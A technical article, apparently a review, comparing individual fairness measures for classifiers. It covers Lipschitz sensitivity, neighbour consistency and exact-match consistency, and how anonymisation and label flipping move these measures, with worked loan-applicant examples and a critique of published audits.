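Here the weight, sim, is a similarity score derived from the inverse of the distance, and a lower value of the measure is better. If every weight were 1, the measure would be one minus pairwise consistency. If the weight is exactly one divided by the distance, each term is the ratio that Lipschitz sensitivity uses, but the measure averages the ratios while sensitivity takes the largest.

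Weights "derived from the inverse" of distance can follow several formulas, and the choice of formula can affect the result more than the predictions do. For the four applicants from the previous section, with the other three as each person's neighbours, weights of 1/distance give a similarity-weighted difference of about 1.6, compared with a sensitivity of 6. Ben and Dev, who are only 0.005 apart, contribute 62% of the total. Another common formula, 1/(1 + distance), gives identical people a weight of 1 and avoids dividing by zero. It reduces the result to about 0.086 and Ben and Dev's contribution to 6%. The largest contribution, about 30%, then comes from Anna and Chloe, who are the furthest apart. Over such short distances the weights are nearly equal, so the measure is almost the same as the unweighted average difference of 0.11.

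The formula also divides by the number of neighbours, not by the sum of the weights, so its value falls when people are further apart. If every distance doubled and every prediction stayed the same, the 1/distance version would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. A fall in this measure can therefore come from more similar predictions or from more distant neighbours.

Zhao and Ng also weight neighbours by similarity, but they compare each person's prediction with a weighted average over the neighbours. Closer neighbours count for more, although gaps in opposite directions can still cancel.

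### Requiring the same label for every similar input

All these measures compare a person only with other people in the data. A stricter test, which is practical for decision trees, requires every possible input similar to a person's to receive the same label as that person. Suppose the bank treats two applicants as similar if their ages differ by at most 2 years and their incomes by at most 1,000, and its tree approves a loan for anyone who earns at least 41,500. Anna earns 41,000, so the inputs similar to hers have incomes from 40,000 to 42,000. The tree rejects Anna but approves some of these inputs, so she fails the test even if nobody similar to her in the dataset earns 41,500 or more. Chloe earns 60,000 and passes, because the tree approves every input similar to hers.

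A decision tree suits this test because each leaf covers a simple region, such as "under 40 and earning at least 41,500". A program can check every input similar to Anna's, without trying them one at a time, by listing the leaves that overlap this set and checking whether they all have the same label. The check is harder for a forest, which combines many trees, because the number of possible combinations of leaves grows quickly with the number of trees.

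A person who passes the strict test has the same label as every neighbour in the similar region. A person can match every neighbour and still fail the test, because the dataset may contain nobody in the part of the region where the label changes. The test also gives each person only a pass or a fail. If 99 of 100 neighbours have the same label as Ben, his exact-match value is 0.99, but he fails the strict test if the remaining neighbour counts as similar.

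Requiring every possible applicant to pass would rule out almost every useful tree. A series of small steps, each between two similar inputs, leads from Anna's record to Chloe's. If the bank refuses Anna and accepts Chloe, the label must change at one of those steps. Unless there are gaps between the possible inputs, only a tree that gives everyone the same label passes everywhere. The share of actual people who pass is therefore more useful than a yes or no for the whole tree.

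### How many neighbours, and from where

AIF360 uses five neighbours by default, Lahoti and colleagues use ten, and Arcolezi and colleagues use 100. Using few neighbours makes each person's result coarse. With five neighbours and hard labels, it can take only six values. A larger number brings people who are not very similar into the comparison.

The same number of neighbours, m, can also be a much larger share of one dataset than of another. Arcolezi and colleagues test on a fifth of each dataset, which is about 9,200 people in Adult, a dataset on US incomes, and about 1,060 in COMPAS, which contains risk scores for criminal defendants in Florida. If the neighbours come from the test set, 100 of them are about 1% of the test set in Adult but over 9% in COMPAS.

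In the extreme case where everyone is everyone else's neighbour, consistency on hard labels depends almost entirely on the share of people the classifier accepts. If that share is p, consistency is approximately 1 − 2p(1 − p), the chance that two random people have the same label. A bank that accepts 30% of applicants would score about 0.58 whichever 30% it chose.

Zemel and colleagues searched the full set of examples to find each person's nearest neighbours as accurately as possible. Searching a smaller test set gives more distant neighbours, which usually lowers the consistency of a classifier whose predictions vary smoothly.

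### Scaling and distance

Feature scaling determines who the neighbours are. Suppose Eva is 34, like Anna, and earns 44,000. On the scale used so far, Eva is closer to Anna than Ben is, at a distance of 0.03 compared with 0.041. Without scaling, Ben is closer, at about 1,000 compared with Eva's 3,000. The consistency function in AIF360 0.2.3 does not scale the features itself.

Scaling features to unit variance can put people in rare categories far from everyone outside them. Lahoti and colleagues give each category its own 0-or-1 column and then divide every feature by its standard deviation. If half the people belong to a category, a difference of 1 in its column becomes a difference of 2. If only 1% belong to it, the difference becomes about 10. That extra distance might be reasonable for a rare medical condition, but it is hard to justify for an unusual job title.

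Which neighbours are nearest also depends on the formula for combining attributes. Gower distance averages the differences across attributes, dividing numerical differences by the attribute's range and counting different categories as 1, so categories don't have to be turned into columns. Euclidean distance squares each difference before adding, so it gives large differences more weight than Gower distance does. Suppose Farid is 15 years older than Anna and earns the same, while Grace is 10 years older than Anna and earns 20,000 more. Farid is closer to Anna by Gower distance (0.15, against 0.20 for Grace), but Grace is closer by Euclidean distance (0.28, against 0.30 for Farid).

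Papers do not always make clear which distance they used to calculate consistency. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* reports that Zemel and colleagues found neighbours with Manhattan distance, which adds the differences without squaring them. The main text of Zemel and colleagues' paper gives neither the distance nor the number of neighbours for this measure, so readers cannot reproduce the consistency figures from that text alone.

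### Protected attributes

The most important choice may be whether the distance includes protected attributes such as gender. Suppose a bank accepts every man and refuses every woman, and that men and women have the same range of ages and incomes. If gender adds a large amount to the distance, each person's nearest neighbours are of the same gender and received the same decision. Consistency is then 1, the highest possible score, even though the bank decides by gender alone. If gender is left out, about half of each person's neighbours received the opposite decision, and consistency falls to about 0.5.

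Lahoti and colleagues leave protected attributes out when they look for neighbours, reasoning that these attributes should not affect the outcome. They also find neighbours in the original records, even when the classifier uses their recoded version, so recoding cannot change who is compared with whom. This seems the right default for detecting discrimination, but other attributes can stand in for the protected ones. If the records include where people live, and most people in an area belong to one ethnic group, the nearest neighbours of someone living there may still come mainly from that group.

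A similarity metric may need to take group membership into account. Zemel and colleagues give the example of two communities, one where high grades in economics predict success at university and another where excellence in sports does. Two applicants with the same grades may then not be equally qualified, but a metric that ignores their communities would treat them as similar. Their method can learn separate attribute weights for each group, but the data used to learn those weights may reflect unfair treatment.

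### Ties and self-neighbours

Ties are common in data with few distinct values, and generalisation creates more of them. Suppose 60 people are identical to Ben, another 200 are tied at the next distance, and m is 100. The software has to pick 40 of the 200, and it may do so arbitrarily, for example by row order. If the 60 share Ben's label and half of the 200 have the opposite one, his consistency on hard labels could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. Including all the tied people, or averaging over them, removes the dependence on row order.

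Near-ties cause a similar problem. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, shows that small changes to the features can alter who counts as a neighbour, and therefore an audit's result, even when every prediction stays the same. Maity proposes measuring "audit volatility", the expected sensitivity of the result under repeated small changes. With hard labels, replacing one neighbour can change a person's value by 0.2 when m = 5, but by only 0.01 when m = 100. A larger m makes the audit steadier but brings in less similar neighbours.

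A search for the records closest to Anna's will normally return her own record, at distance 0. The code in AIF360 0.2.3 does not remove it, so the default five neighbours are usually Anna and four other people. Her label always matches itself, so including it shrinks every gap by a fifth. If the other four people all have the opposite label, her value is 0.2 instead of 0. fairdo retrieves one extra neighbour and drops the first result, which works unless a duplicate record comes first. cleanlab, a package for finding errors in datasets, has a function that corrects neighbour lists for exact duplicates, but its developers generally discourage relying on it.

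Counting each record as one of its own five neighbours would raise a consistency of 0.80 among the other four to 0.84, a gain of 5%. For comparison, Lahoti and colleagues' method improved consistency by 3.3% on census data, 6% on COMPAS and 9% on credit data when tuned for both accuracy and fairness.

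## Why the measures can move in opposite directions

A low Lipschitz sensitivity guarantees a high neighbour consistency as long as the neighbours are close, but a high neighbour consistency doesn't guarantee a low Lipschitz sensitivity. Neither measure determines how often neighbours receive the same hard label, because that also depends on how far their scores are from the threshold. A change to the training data can therefore improve one measure and worsen another, even when testers calculate both correctly.

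### From sensitivity to neighbour consistency

Suppose that scores change by at most c per unit of distance between any two people within a radius τ of each other. As mentioned earlier, Zhao and Ng prove that nobody's score then differs from the average score of the neighbours within τ by more than cτ. Write wⱼ for the weight of neighbour j in that average. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and equal weights of 1/m give the average that neighbour consistency uses. For person i,

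|f(xᵢ) − Σⱼ wⱼ f(xⱼ)| = |Σⱼ wⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))|

≤ Σⱼ wⱼ |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)|

≤ Σⱼ wⱼ · c · d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

≤ cτ.

The equality holds because the weights add up to 1, so f(xᵢ) can move inside the sum. The next line uses the triangle inequality, by which the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes. The line after it applies the limit c to each neighbour, and the last line holds because no neighbour is more than τ away.

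With c = 1 and τ = 0.05, every score is within 0.05 of the neighbours' average, so neighbour consistency is at least 0.95. The proof also covers pairwise consistency, because the second line is the average gap that pairwise consistency subtracts from one. The third line gives a sharper limit, c times the person's average distance to the neighbours. The sharper limit helps when testers use the m nearest neighbours, because τ must then be at least the distance to the farthest neighbour anyone has. One applicant with an unusual record can make cτ too large to be useful for the whole dataset, but the sharper limit still holds for each person.

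The converse fails because opposite gaps can cancel, as they did for the person who scored 0.50 among neighbours at 0.10 and 0.90. The same happens in a row of evenly spaced people whose scores rise in equal steps. The score of anyone with equally many neighbours on each side equals the neighbours' average, whether the step is 0.001 or 0.1. Zhao and Ng therefore also report the mean, median, root mean square and maximum of the absolute differences between neighbours.

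Even without the cancellation, consistency doesn't limit sensitivity. Consistency with m equally weighted neighbours uses distances only to decide who the neighbours are. If every distance halves, everyone keeps the same neighbours and the consistency stays the same, but the sensitivity doubles. A classifier with a consistency of 0.99 can therefore have a sensitivity of 0.1 or of 1,000.

Perfect neighbour consistency is an exception. If every score equals the average of its neighbours' scores, then the neighbours of the person with the highest score must all have that score too, since a lower one would pull the average down. The same applies to their neighbours, and so on. When chains of neighbours within τ link everybody, a classifier with perfect neighbour consistency must therefore give everybody the same score, so its sensitivity is 0.

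### From scores to hard labels

Exact-match consistency has no similar guarantee. If it compares scores, it can be 0 however low the sensitivity is. If it compares hard labels, whether low sensitivity guarantees a match depends on each person's margin, the distance between their score and the threshold.

Suppose again that scores change by at most c per unit of distance within τ. Then a person whose score is farther than cτ from the threshold t has the same hard label as every neighbour within τ. If the person's score is above t + cτ, every neighbour's score is above t, and they all get a yes. If it is below t − cτ, every neighbour's score is below t, and they all get a no.

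Anna, Ben and Chloe satisfy the limit with c = 1. At a threshold of 0.5 and a radius of 0.05, the margin condition covers anyone who scores below 0.45 or above 0.55. It covers Chloe but not Anna or Ben, who get opposite labels.

Dividing the margin by c gives the radius within which a person's label cannot change: 0.20 for Chloe, 0.02 for Ben and 0.01 for Anna. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call this radius a certificate in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on neural networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant. Engineers use it to guarantee that small changes to an input, accidental or malicious, won't alter the classification. The general formula divides the difference between the two highest class scores by the Lipschitz constant and by a further factor, √2 for Euclidean distance, because the highest score can fall while the second-highest rises. For two classes whose scores add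 up to 1, this gives the same radius as dividing the margin by c.

Brau and colleagues emphasise that a large radius requires both a large margin and a small constant. An ordinary network can have a large margin at some input and lose it a short distance away because its scores are steep. A network with a constant of 1 can also have such small margins that its certificates are correct but close to 0, so Brau and colleagues recommend training methods that reward large margins. A fairness audit that reports only sensitivity leaves out the margins, so readers can't work out how far anyone's input can move before their hard label might change.

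Auditors who have both figures can calculate a minimum for exact-match consistency among neighbours within τ. It is the share of people whose margin exceeds cτ, because each of them gets the same prediction as all of those neighbours. For the people in a test set, c can be the largest ratio found in testing. To cover people outside it, c must hold for every possible input. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a safe value, but Brau and colleagues note that it is typically far too high, which makes the radii too small to be useful.

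### Fixed and random thresholds

Applying a threshold can undo much of the fairness in the scores. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) study how to turn probability scores into definite decisions. They construct a set of very similar people, half with scores just above 0.5 and half with scores just below. The scores differ so little that they satisfy the Lipschitz condition with a constant of 1. They then apply an existing method that gives each person a separate threshold, using a hash function to scramble the person's record into a number. Any two people now get opposite decisions about half the time, as they would if each decision were a separate coin toss.

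Using a single random threshold for everyone, as in the earlier loan example, avoids this. If the bank draws the threshold uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls between two people's scores equals the difference between those scores, which is 3% for Anna and Ben. Wu and colleagues prove that this method preserves the fairness of the original scores in expectation.

A threshold drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 separates two people with probability equal to the difference in their scores. Pairwise consistency on scores therefore equals exact-match consistency on hard labels averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A bank uses only one threshold, and if it lies among many people's scores, exact-match consistency can be much lower than this average.

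Random thresholds also have drawbacks. If everyone scores between 0.48 and 0.52, a shared random threshold approves everybody 48% of the time and nobody 48% of the time. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that usually gives close people the same threshold and distant people unrelated ones. If the scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the chance that two people get different decisions is at most 1.5 times their distance, plus a small allowance. They also prove that some allowance is unavoidable when a bank chooses from a finite list of thresholds. For example, if there are 100 equally likely thresholds and at least one separates some applicants, two almost identical applicants can have a 1% chance of getting different decisions.

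### Eight applicants

In this constructed example, eight applicants differ only in one attribute, x, which runs from 1 to 8. The threshold is 0.5, and m = 4.

| x | Score | Hard label | Four nearest neighbours | Neighbours with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | no | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.20 | no | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.35 | no | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.45 | no | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2 |
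| 5 | 0.55 | yes | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.65 | yes | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.80 | yes | 4, 5, 6, 8 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.90 | yes | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3 |

The sensitivity is 0.15, which is the size of the step between applicants 2 and 3 and of the step between 6 and 7. Pairs that are farther apart can't exceed it, because their ratio is an average of the steps between them. Of the 32 person-neighbour pairs, 22 have matching labels, so exact-match consistency on hard labels is 22/32, or 0.6875.

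Over all eight applicants, neighbour consistency on scores is 0.878 and pairwise consistency is 0.791. They differ because positive and negative gaps between an applicant's score and the neighbours' scores cancel when the neighbours' scores are averaged. For example, applicant 4's score is 0.0125 from the neighbours' average, but it differs from each neighbour's score by 0.1625 on average.

Dividing the margins by 0.15 gives certificates of 2.67, 2, 1 and 0.33 for applicants 1 to 4. The closest people with the opposite label are 4, 3, 2 and 1 away. The certificates are correct but conservative, because they are calculated as if scores approached the threshold at the steepest rate found anywhere.

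### Merging the applicants into bands

Suppose the bank generalises x into two bands, 1–4 and 5–8, and the retrained classifier gives everyone in a band the mean of the band's original scores. The lower band scores 0.275 and the upper band 0.725. The hard labels stay the same. To measure distances between bands, testers have to give each band a number. The table shows the results for two ways of doing this, and for applying the new scores to the original values of x.

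| Predictions and distances | Sensitivity (scores) | Neighbour consistency (scores) | Pairwise consistency (scores) | Exact match (hard labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, original x | 0.15 | 0.878 | 0.791 | 0.6875 |
| Band scores, bands coded 1 and 2 | 0.45 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.75 |
| Band scores, bands coded 2.5 and 6.5 | 0.1125 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.75 |
| Band scores, original x | 0.45 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.6875 |

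If the bands are coded 1 and 2, the two scores differ by 0.45 over a distance of 1, so sensitivity triples. Exact match improves, because each applicant's four neighbours are now the other three in their band and one from the other band. If the bands are coded by their midpoints, 2.5 and 6.5, the same score difference occurs over a distance of 4, and both measures improve. If distance is still measured on the original x, applicants 4 and 5 are 1 apart and their scores differ by 0.45, so sensitivity worsens and exact match does not change.

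Rescaling changes the result again. If testers rescale x so that the data always runs from 0 to 1, sensitivity is 1.05 before generalisation and 0.45 after it. The second figure is the same under either coding because the two bands end up exactly 1 apart. Sensitivity therefore falls by more than half, even under the coding that made it three times worse without rescaling.

The results also depend on the number of neighbours, m. With m = 2, exact match on the original records is 0.875. After generalisation, everyone's two nearest neighbours are people in the same band with identical records, so exact match rises to 1. If testers also limit sensitivity to each person's nearest neighbours, as Arcolezi and colleagues do, every ratio is undefined, or 0 if the program adds a tiny constant to the distances. Sensitivity then does not reflect the 0.45 gap between the two bands' scores.

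A measure can change direction as generalisation increases. In the next table, the bank merges the applicants into bands of two, then four, then eight.

| People per band | Sensitivity, bands numbered 1, 2, … | Sensitivity, bands coded by midpoint | Sensitivity, rescaled to 0–1 | Exact match (hard labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.6875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
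| 4 | 0.45 | 0.1125 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 8 | undefined | undefined | undefined | 1 |

Sensitivity worsens with numbered bands until the last merger, which leaves no distinct records to compare, but it improves throughout with midpoints or rescaling. With two people per band, exact-match consistency depends on how the software breaks ties, so it could rise or fall compared with the original records. A single band gives every applicant the same score of 0.5 and therefore a loan, so agreement is perfect.

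Midpoints improved sensitivity here partly because the applicants are evenly spaced. If everyone in the lower band were at x = 1 and everyone in the upper band at x = 8, the band scores would be 0.10 and 0.90. Dividing the score difference of 0.80 by the applicants' true distance of 7 gives a ratio of 0.114, but the midpoints are only 4 apart, which raises the ratio to 0.20.

### Flattening the scores with noise

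Noise in the training data tends to pull scores together. Suppose the bank records each past borrower's outcome by randomised response, again with a 3/4 chance of the true answer. A classifier that learned these noisy outcomes perfectly would turn a score of p into 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.5p. Applicant 1's score would rise from 0.10 to 0.30 and applicant 8's would fall from 0.90 to 0.70. Score differences would halve, so sensitivity would improve from 0.15 to 0.075. The margins would also halve, so every certificate and hard label would stay the same, and exact match would remain 0.6875.

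A real classifier also makes errors, which matter more when the scores are bunched around the threshold. In an extreme case, noise flattens the eight scores to 0.48, 0.51, 0.49, 0.52, 0.48, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51. The largest step is now 0.04, so sensitivity improves from 0.15 to 0.04. But the hard labels now alternate between no and yes from one applicant to the next. Only 14 of the 32 pairs match, so exact match falls from 0.6875 to 0.4375.

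The certificates explain this result. Sensitivity fell by a factor of nearly 4, but applicant 1's margin fell by a factor of 20, from 0.40 to 0.02, so their certificate fell from 2.67 to 0.5. No applicant's certificate now reaches 1, so the margin condition guarantees nothing, even about adjacent applicants.

Consistency on scores improves along with sensitivity, to 0.983 for neighbour consistency and 0.979 for the pairwise version. The average exact match over all thresholds is also 0.979, by the identity above. At a threshold of 0.45 or 0.55, everyone would get the same label and exact match would be 1. The bank's threshold of 0.5 is one of the few that fall among the flattened scores.

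The reverse can also happen. If the scores alternated between 0.55 and 0.95, sensitivity would worsen from 0.15 to 0.40, but exact match would be 1 because all eight applicants would get the loan. They might still object to the different scores if the score also set their interest rate.

### What drives the measures apart

A change to the data can change predictions, distances and neighbourhoods separately. The two codings of the bands had identical predictions and neighbourhoods, and sensitivity was 0.45 under one and 0.1125 under the other only because the distances differed. Exact match rose from 0.6875 to 0.75 without any change in the hard labels, only because applicants 4 and 5 were compared with different people. Zhao and Ng similarly note that their own measure can change for a person when the comparison group changes, even if that person's prediction doesn't.

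Suppressing records can move the measures in opposite directions without changing any predictions, because it changes applicants' neighbours and the set of distances between them. Suppose the bank deletes applicants 3 and 6 from the original test records. The steepest remaining slope is between applicants 2 and 4, whose scores differ by 0.25 over a distance of 2, so sensitivity improves from 0.15 to 0.125. Each remaining applicant now has only two others with the same label, so two of its four neighbours must have a different label, and exact match falls to 0.5.

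The measures can also move in opposite directions because sensitivity is a maximum over pairs, while the consistency measures are means. The last row of the first table of bands isolates this effect, because both sensitivity and pairwise consistency use scores and the original distances in that row. Sensitivity worsens because generalisation creates a jump between applicants 4 and 5. Pairwise consistency improves from 0.791 to 0.859 because the differences within each band disappear, and these involve more pairs. In a test set of 10,000 people with 100 neighbours each, one pair can determine the sensitivity but can change exact match by at most 0.000002.

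The flattened scores isolate the effect of using hard labels. Sensitivity and pairwise consistency both improved when measured on scores, and only the measure that compares hard labels got worse. The number of adjacent pairs of applicants with opposite labels rose from one to seven, but sensitivity on hard labels stayed at 1 because one such pair is enough to produce that value.

Arcolezi and colleagues explain part of this pattern in their anonymisation experiments, where the measures sometimes diverged. They attribute the improvement in two of their measures to more homogeneous inputs. They say the two improved at different speeds because one uses the size of the gap between predictions, while the other uses only whether the predictions match. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves out how the records are coded and the difference between a maximum and a mean, both of which affect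 their Lipschitz measure. They describe a theoretical account of how anonymisation influences fairness as an open challenge.

Testers can separate some of these causes by first applying the new predictions to the original records and then switching to the generalised records. For the eight applicants with midpoint coding, sensitivity goes from 0.15 to 0.45 in the first step and to 0.1125 in the second. Sensitivity improves by a quarter overall because the distance that the testers assign to the closest applicants increases fourfold, which outweighs a threefold deterioration in how the classifier treats them.

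## Experiments on anonymised and noised training data

The constructed example of eight applicants shows that generalisation can move the measures in opposite directions, but it can't show whether this happens with real records. The main evidence on that comes from Arcolezi and colleagues, who trained classifiers on original and anonymised versions of three datasets and compared the classifiers' individual and group fairness.

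### How the audit worked

The Adult dataset describes 45,849 people by ten attributes, and the classifier predicts whether each person earns more than the median income. The task is similar for ACSIncome, which contains newer US census data. Arcolezi and colleagues used a random tenth of it, or about 160,000 people. COMPAS covers 5,278 defendants, and the classifier predicts whether an existing risk tool scored each defendant above 3 out of 10, so it learns to imitate the tool rather than to predict crime.

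Arcolezi and colleagues split each dataset at random into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%), and repeated every experiment 40 times. They anonymised the training set at 14 values of k from 1 to 100, where k = 1 leaves the data unchanged. In some runs they also required 2-diversity, or t-closeness with t at 0.45, 0.50 or 0.55. The main classifier was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, with its default settings. They generalised the test records in the same way as the training records and compared each person with 100 neighbours.

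They treated every attribute except the outcome, even gender and race, as part of the quasi-identifier, which makes almost everyone unique and anonymisation very hard. The software could not reach the higher values of k with a suppression limit of 15% or less, so they allowed it to delete up to 20% of the records, or about 7,300 of the 36,700 people in the Adult training set.

The table shows the results for Adult, with gender as the protected attribute. "Neighbourhood disagreement" is the paper's exact-match measure, assuming it counts mismatches.

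| Measure | k-anonymity | Added requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | worse for k from 2 to 50 | worse with 0.55-closeness, better with 2-diversity or 0.45-closeness |
| Similarity-weighted difference | better, and nearly zero from k = 10 | better |
| Neighbourhood disagreement | better, mostly at small k | better |
| Equal opportunity difference | from 0.2 to nearly 0.8 at k = 100 | nearly 0.8 with t-closeness |
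| Statistical parity difference | from 0.38 to almost 0.68 at k = 100 | almost 0.68 with t-closeness |

An equal opportunity difference of 0.8 is extreme. It would arise, for example, if the classifier recognised 90% of high earners of one gender and only 10% of the other. Yet from k = 10, neighbours received almost identical predictions, judging by the similarity-weighted difference. With race as the protected attribute, the group differences on Adult rose only slightly, and only at some values of k. On COMPAS and ACSIncome, at least two of the three group measures got worse for both gender and race. (The third is the difference in accuracy between groups.) Overall accuracy also fell as the privacy requirements became stricter.

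### Why sensitivity depended on the method

The sensitivity results probably differ because only some of the methods require both outcomes in every equivalence class. The outcome is the sensitive attribute here, and about half of the people are above the income threshold because it is the median. A class that contains only high earners therefore differs from the whole table by about 0.5. A limit of 0.55 allows such a class, so 0.55-closeness adds almost nothing to k-anonymity, and sensitivity worsened under both. A limit of 0.45 requires at least about 5% of each class to have the rarer outcome, and 2-diversity requires at least one person with each outcome in every class.

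Mixed classes keep the scores away from 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier scores everyone in a class by the share of positive outcomes in that class. Classes of ten that satisfy 2-diversity then score between 0.1 and 0.9, so two of them differ by at most 0.8, whereas two unmixed classes can differ by 1. In a class of two, the only possible score is 0.5. Sensitivity improves in this case because the classifier has little left to learn, and Arcolezi and colleagues found the lowest accuracy at k = 2 under these stricter methods. This explanation is inferred from the definitions and works best at small k. In a class of 100, 2-diversity permits scores from 0.01 to 0.99, so any improvement there must have another main cause, perhaps the extra generalisation needed to mix the classes.

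The loose limits also explain why the audit doesn't conflict with an earlier proof that t-closeness with carefully chosen parameters implies common forms of group fairness. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, describes the proof. With an even split of outcomes, limits of 0.50 and 0.55 rule out nothing, so there is no reason to expect them to protect groups.

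### Testing the homogeneity explanation

Arcolezi and colleagues attribute the improvement in the two averaged measures to more homogeneous inputs. If they are right, the improvement should appear with any deterministic classifier, since each gives identical records identical scores. It appeared with all four types they tried (XGBoost, LightGBM, random forests and a neural network), and the median results were nearly the same for each. The neural network result is the most informative because the other three classifiers all combine decision trees.

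The size of the equivalence classes determines how strong this effect can be. The test set is a quarter of the size of the training set, so a class with 404 training records will have about 101 test records. Each of these test records then has 100 identical neighbours, and both averaged measures are perfect for it, even if the classifier gives each class a random score. If the classes were equally large, this would happen throughout Adult once generalisation reduced the data to about 90 classes, and throughout COMPAS at about 10. Real classes vary in size, and k sets only their minimum, so the share of neighbours at distance 0 would show how much of the improvement is automatic.

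The limit of 100 neighbours may also explain part of the sensitivity result. As long as some classes are small, their members still have neighbours in other classes, and one large jump is enough to worsen the maximum. Once everyone's neighbours are identical, as with the bank's two bands at m = 2, the measure does not detect the jumps that remain in the classifier. This would fit the finding that sensitivity tended to worsen only up to k = 50, but it is an inference that Arcolezi and colleagues did not test.

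Larger distances in the generalised data could also make the similarity-weighted difference fall faster than neighbourhood disagreement, which ignores distance once it has selected the neighbours. Suppose that before generalisation Anna has a neighbour at distance 0.05 whose score differs from hers by 0.03. With weights of one divided by the distance, that neighbour contributes 0.6 to the weighted difference. If the nearest different record after generalisation is at distance 1 and its score differs by 0.3, it contributes only 0.3, although the gap in scores is ten times larger.

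However, greater distances would also tend to lower sensitivity, and sensitivity rose under k-anonymity. Identical neighbours therefore seem more likely than greater distances to be the main cause of the near-zero values. The rise in sensitivity would be expected if the coding put neighbouring categories close together while their scores moved apart, as happened when the bank numbered its two bands 1 and 2. This remains uncertain because Arcolezi and colleagues do not describe how they turned the generalised categories into numbers.

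Arcolezi and colleagues' experiment on suppression is harder to interpret. They fixed k at 10 and t at 0.5, and raised the share of records that the software could delete from 10% to 50%. All three individual measures got worse, while the group measures showed no consistent trend. They argue that deletion makes local neighbourhoods sparser and predictions there less consistent. But they describe applying only the generalisation to the test set, not the deletions. If the neighbours came from the test set, deleting training records could not have made the neighbourhoods sparser.

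Samarati's trade-off between deletion and generalisation suggests another reason. Software allowed to delete more records doesn't need to generalise the rest as much, so the test records stay more detailed and fewer of them are identical. This would also explain why accuracy was usually stable or slightly better with more suppression. If so, the experiment supports the homogeneity explanation but doesn't show that deleting unusual people makes a classifier less consistent. Testing that would require varying the deletions while keeping the generalisation fixed.

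Homogeneity alone doesn't explain the large gap between men and women. Arcolezi and colleagues say that generalisation and suppression distort the relationship between the attributes and the outcome. For example, the software may keep gender while removing detail from other attributes. Gender has only two values in these data, so the software can either keep it or remove it entirely, whereas it can make age and education steadily coarser. If it keeps gender, a classifier with little other information may rely on gender more. Neighbours would then usually have the same gender and the same prediction, so both the group gap and the agreement between neighbours would rise. Checking which attributes each model relied on would show whether this happened.

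A better test of the individual measures would generalise the training and test data separately. *Learning from Anonymized and Incomplete Tabular Data* (2026) uses this design to study how to train classifiers on partly generalised records, changing the training data, the test data or both. For fairness, the most useful step would be the one suggested for the eight applicants, which applies the new predictions to the original records. Any improvement that remained could not be due to the records having become identical.

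### How much evidence the audit provides

The audit covers six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, but these may not be six independent tests of individual fairness, because none of the three individual measures uses the protected attribute in its formula. If Arcolezi and colleagues trained the same models on the same records and only switched from gender to race when they compared groups, the individual results would repeat, and the evidence would come from three datasets. The 40 runs resplit the same people, so they don't add new populations either.

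The paper contradicts itself about ACSIncome. It states that the similarity-weighted difference generally got worse on this dataset under all three methods, but the next paragraph states that it improved on all three datasets. Both statements cite the same ACSIncome charts. The first ends a passage about sensitivity, so its abbreviation may be wrong. The appendix fits this reading, because it describes the sensitivity trends as varied and the effect on individual fairness as generally positive. Until the paper is corrected, the improvement is clearest on Adult.

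Arcolezi and colleagues have already corrected another error. The abstract of an early version said that anonymisation could worsen group fairness by "up to four orders of magnitude", a factor of 10,000. An equal opportunity difference that starts at 0.2 can grow at most fivefold, since it cannot exceed 1. In the version published in October 2025, they changed the phrase to "up to fourfold", which matches the rise from 0.2 to nearly 0.8.

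The fourfold figure also comes from an unfavourable setting, because the main results use the median income as the threshold. When Arcolezi and colleagues varied the threshold from the lowest decile to the highest, the group gaps were largest near the middle. The gaps were smaller with thresholds below the 30th or above the 70th percentile, but anonymisation still made them worse than with the original data. The two averaged individual measures generally improved at every threshold.

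They also repeated the audit on samples of 10% to 100% of each dataset and found much the same pattern. But at 10%, the COMPAS test set has only about 106 people, so a person's 100 nearest neighbours include nearly everyone, and agreement among them is weak evidence that similar people in particular are treated alike.

### Flipping labels so that similar people agree

*iFlipper* (Zhang, Tae and colleagues, 2022) changes some of the recorded outcomes in the training data so that similar people have the same outcome more often. It leaves people's attributes unchanged, unlike anonymisation, which alters only the attributes.

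iFlipper starts with a similarity weight for every pair of people whom the user considers similar. If the two people have different labels, the pair's weight is added to the total violation. The user sets a limit on this total, and iFlipper tries to meet it by changing as few labels as possible. Without the aim of changing few labels, the task would be trivial, because giving everyone the same label removes every violation.

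Changing one label at a time doesn't always remove every violation. Suppose four borrowers stand in a row, each similar only to those next to them, and their labels are yes, yes, no and no. The only violation is between the middle two. Flipping either of their labels moves the violation to another pair, so a method that looks for a single flip that reduces the number of violations stops, although two flips could remove the violation.

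Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of changes is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. iFlipper therefore finds an approximate solution in four steps:

1. It lets labels take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the task into a linear program that a computer can solve quickly.
2. It adjusts the solution, without making it worse, until all the fractional labels have the same value, α.
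3. It moves all the labels at α to 0 or all of them to 1. The total violation changes in a straight line as α changes, so at least one of the two ends is no worse than the current value.
4. It restores original labels for as long as the total violation stays within the limit.

The third step is why the result always respects the limit. Rounding each label to the nearest whole number can break it.

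The researchers tested the resulting classifiers on unchanged records, so changes in measured consistency could only come from the predictions. Their consistency score is pairwise consistency weighted so that closer pairs count more. It divides by the sum of the weights, unlike the similarity-weighted difference in the anonymisation audit. They left attributes such as gender and race out of the distance.

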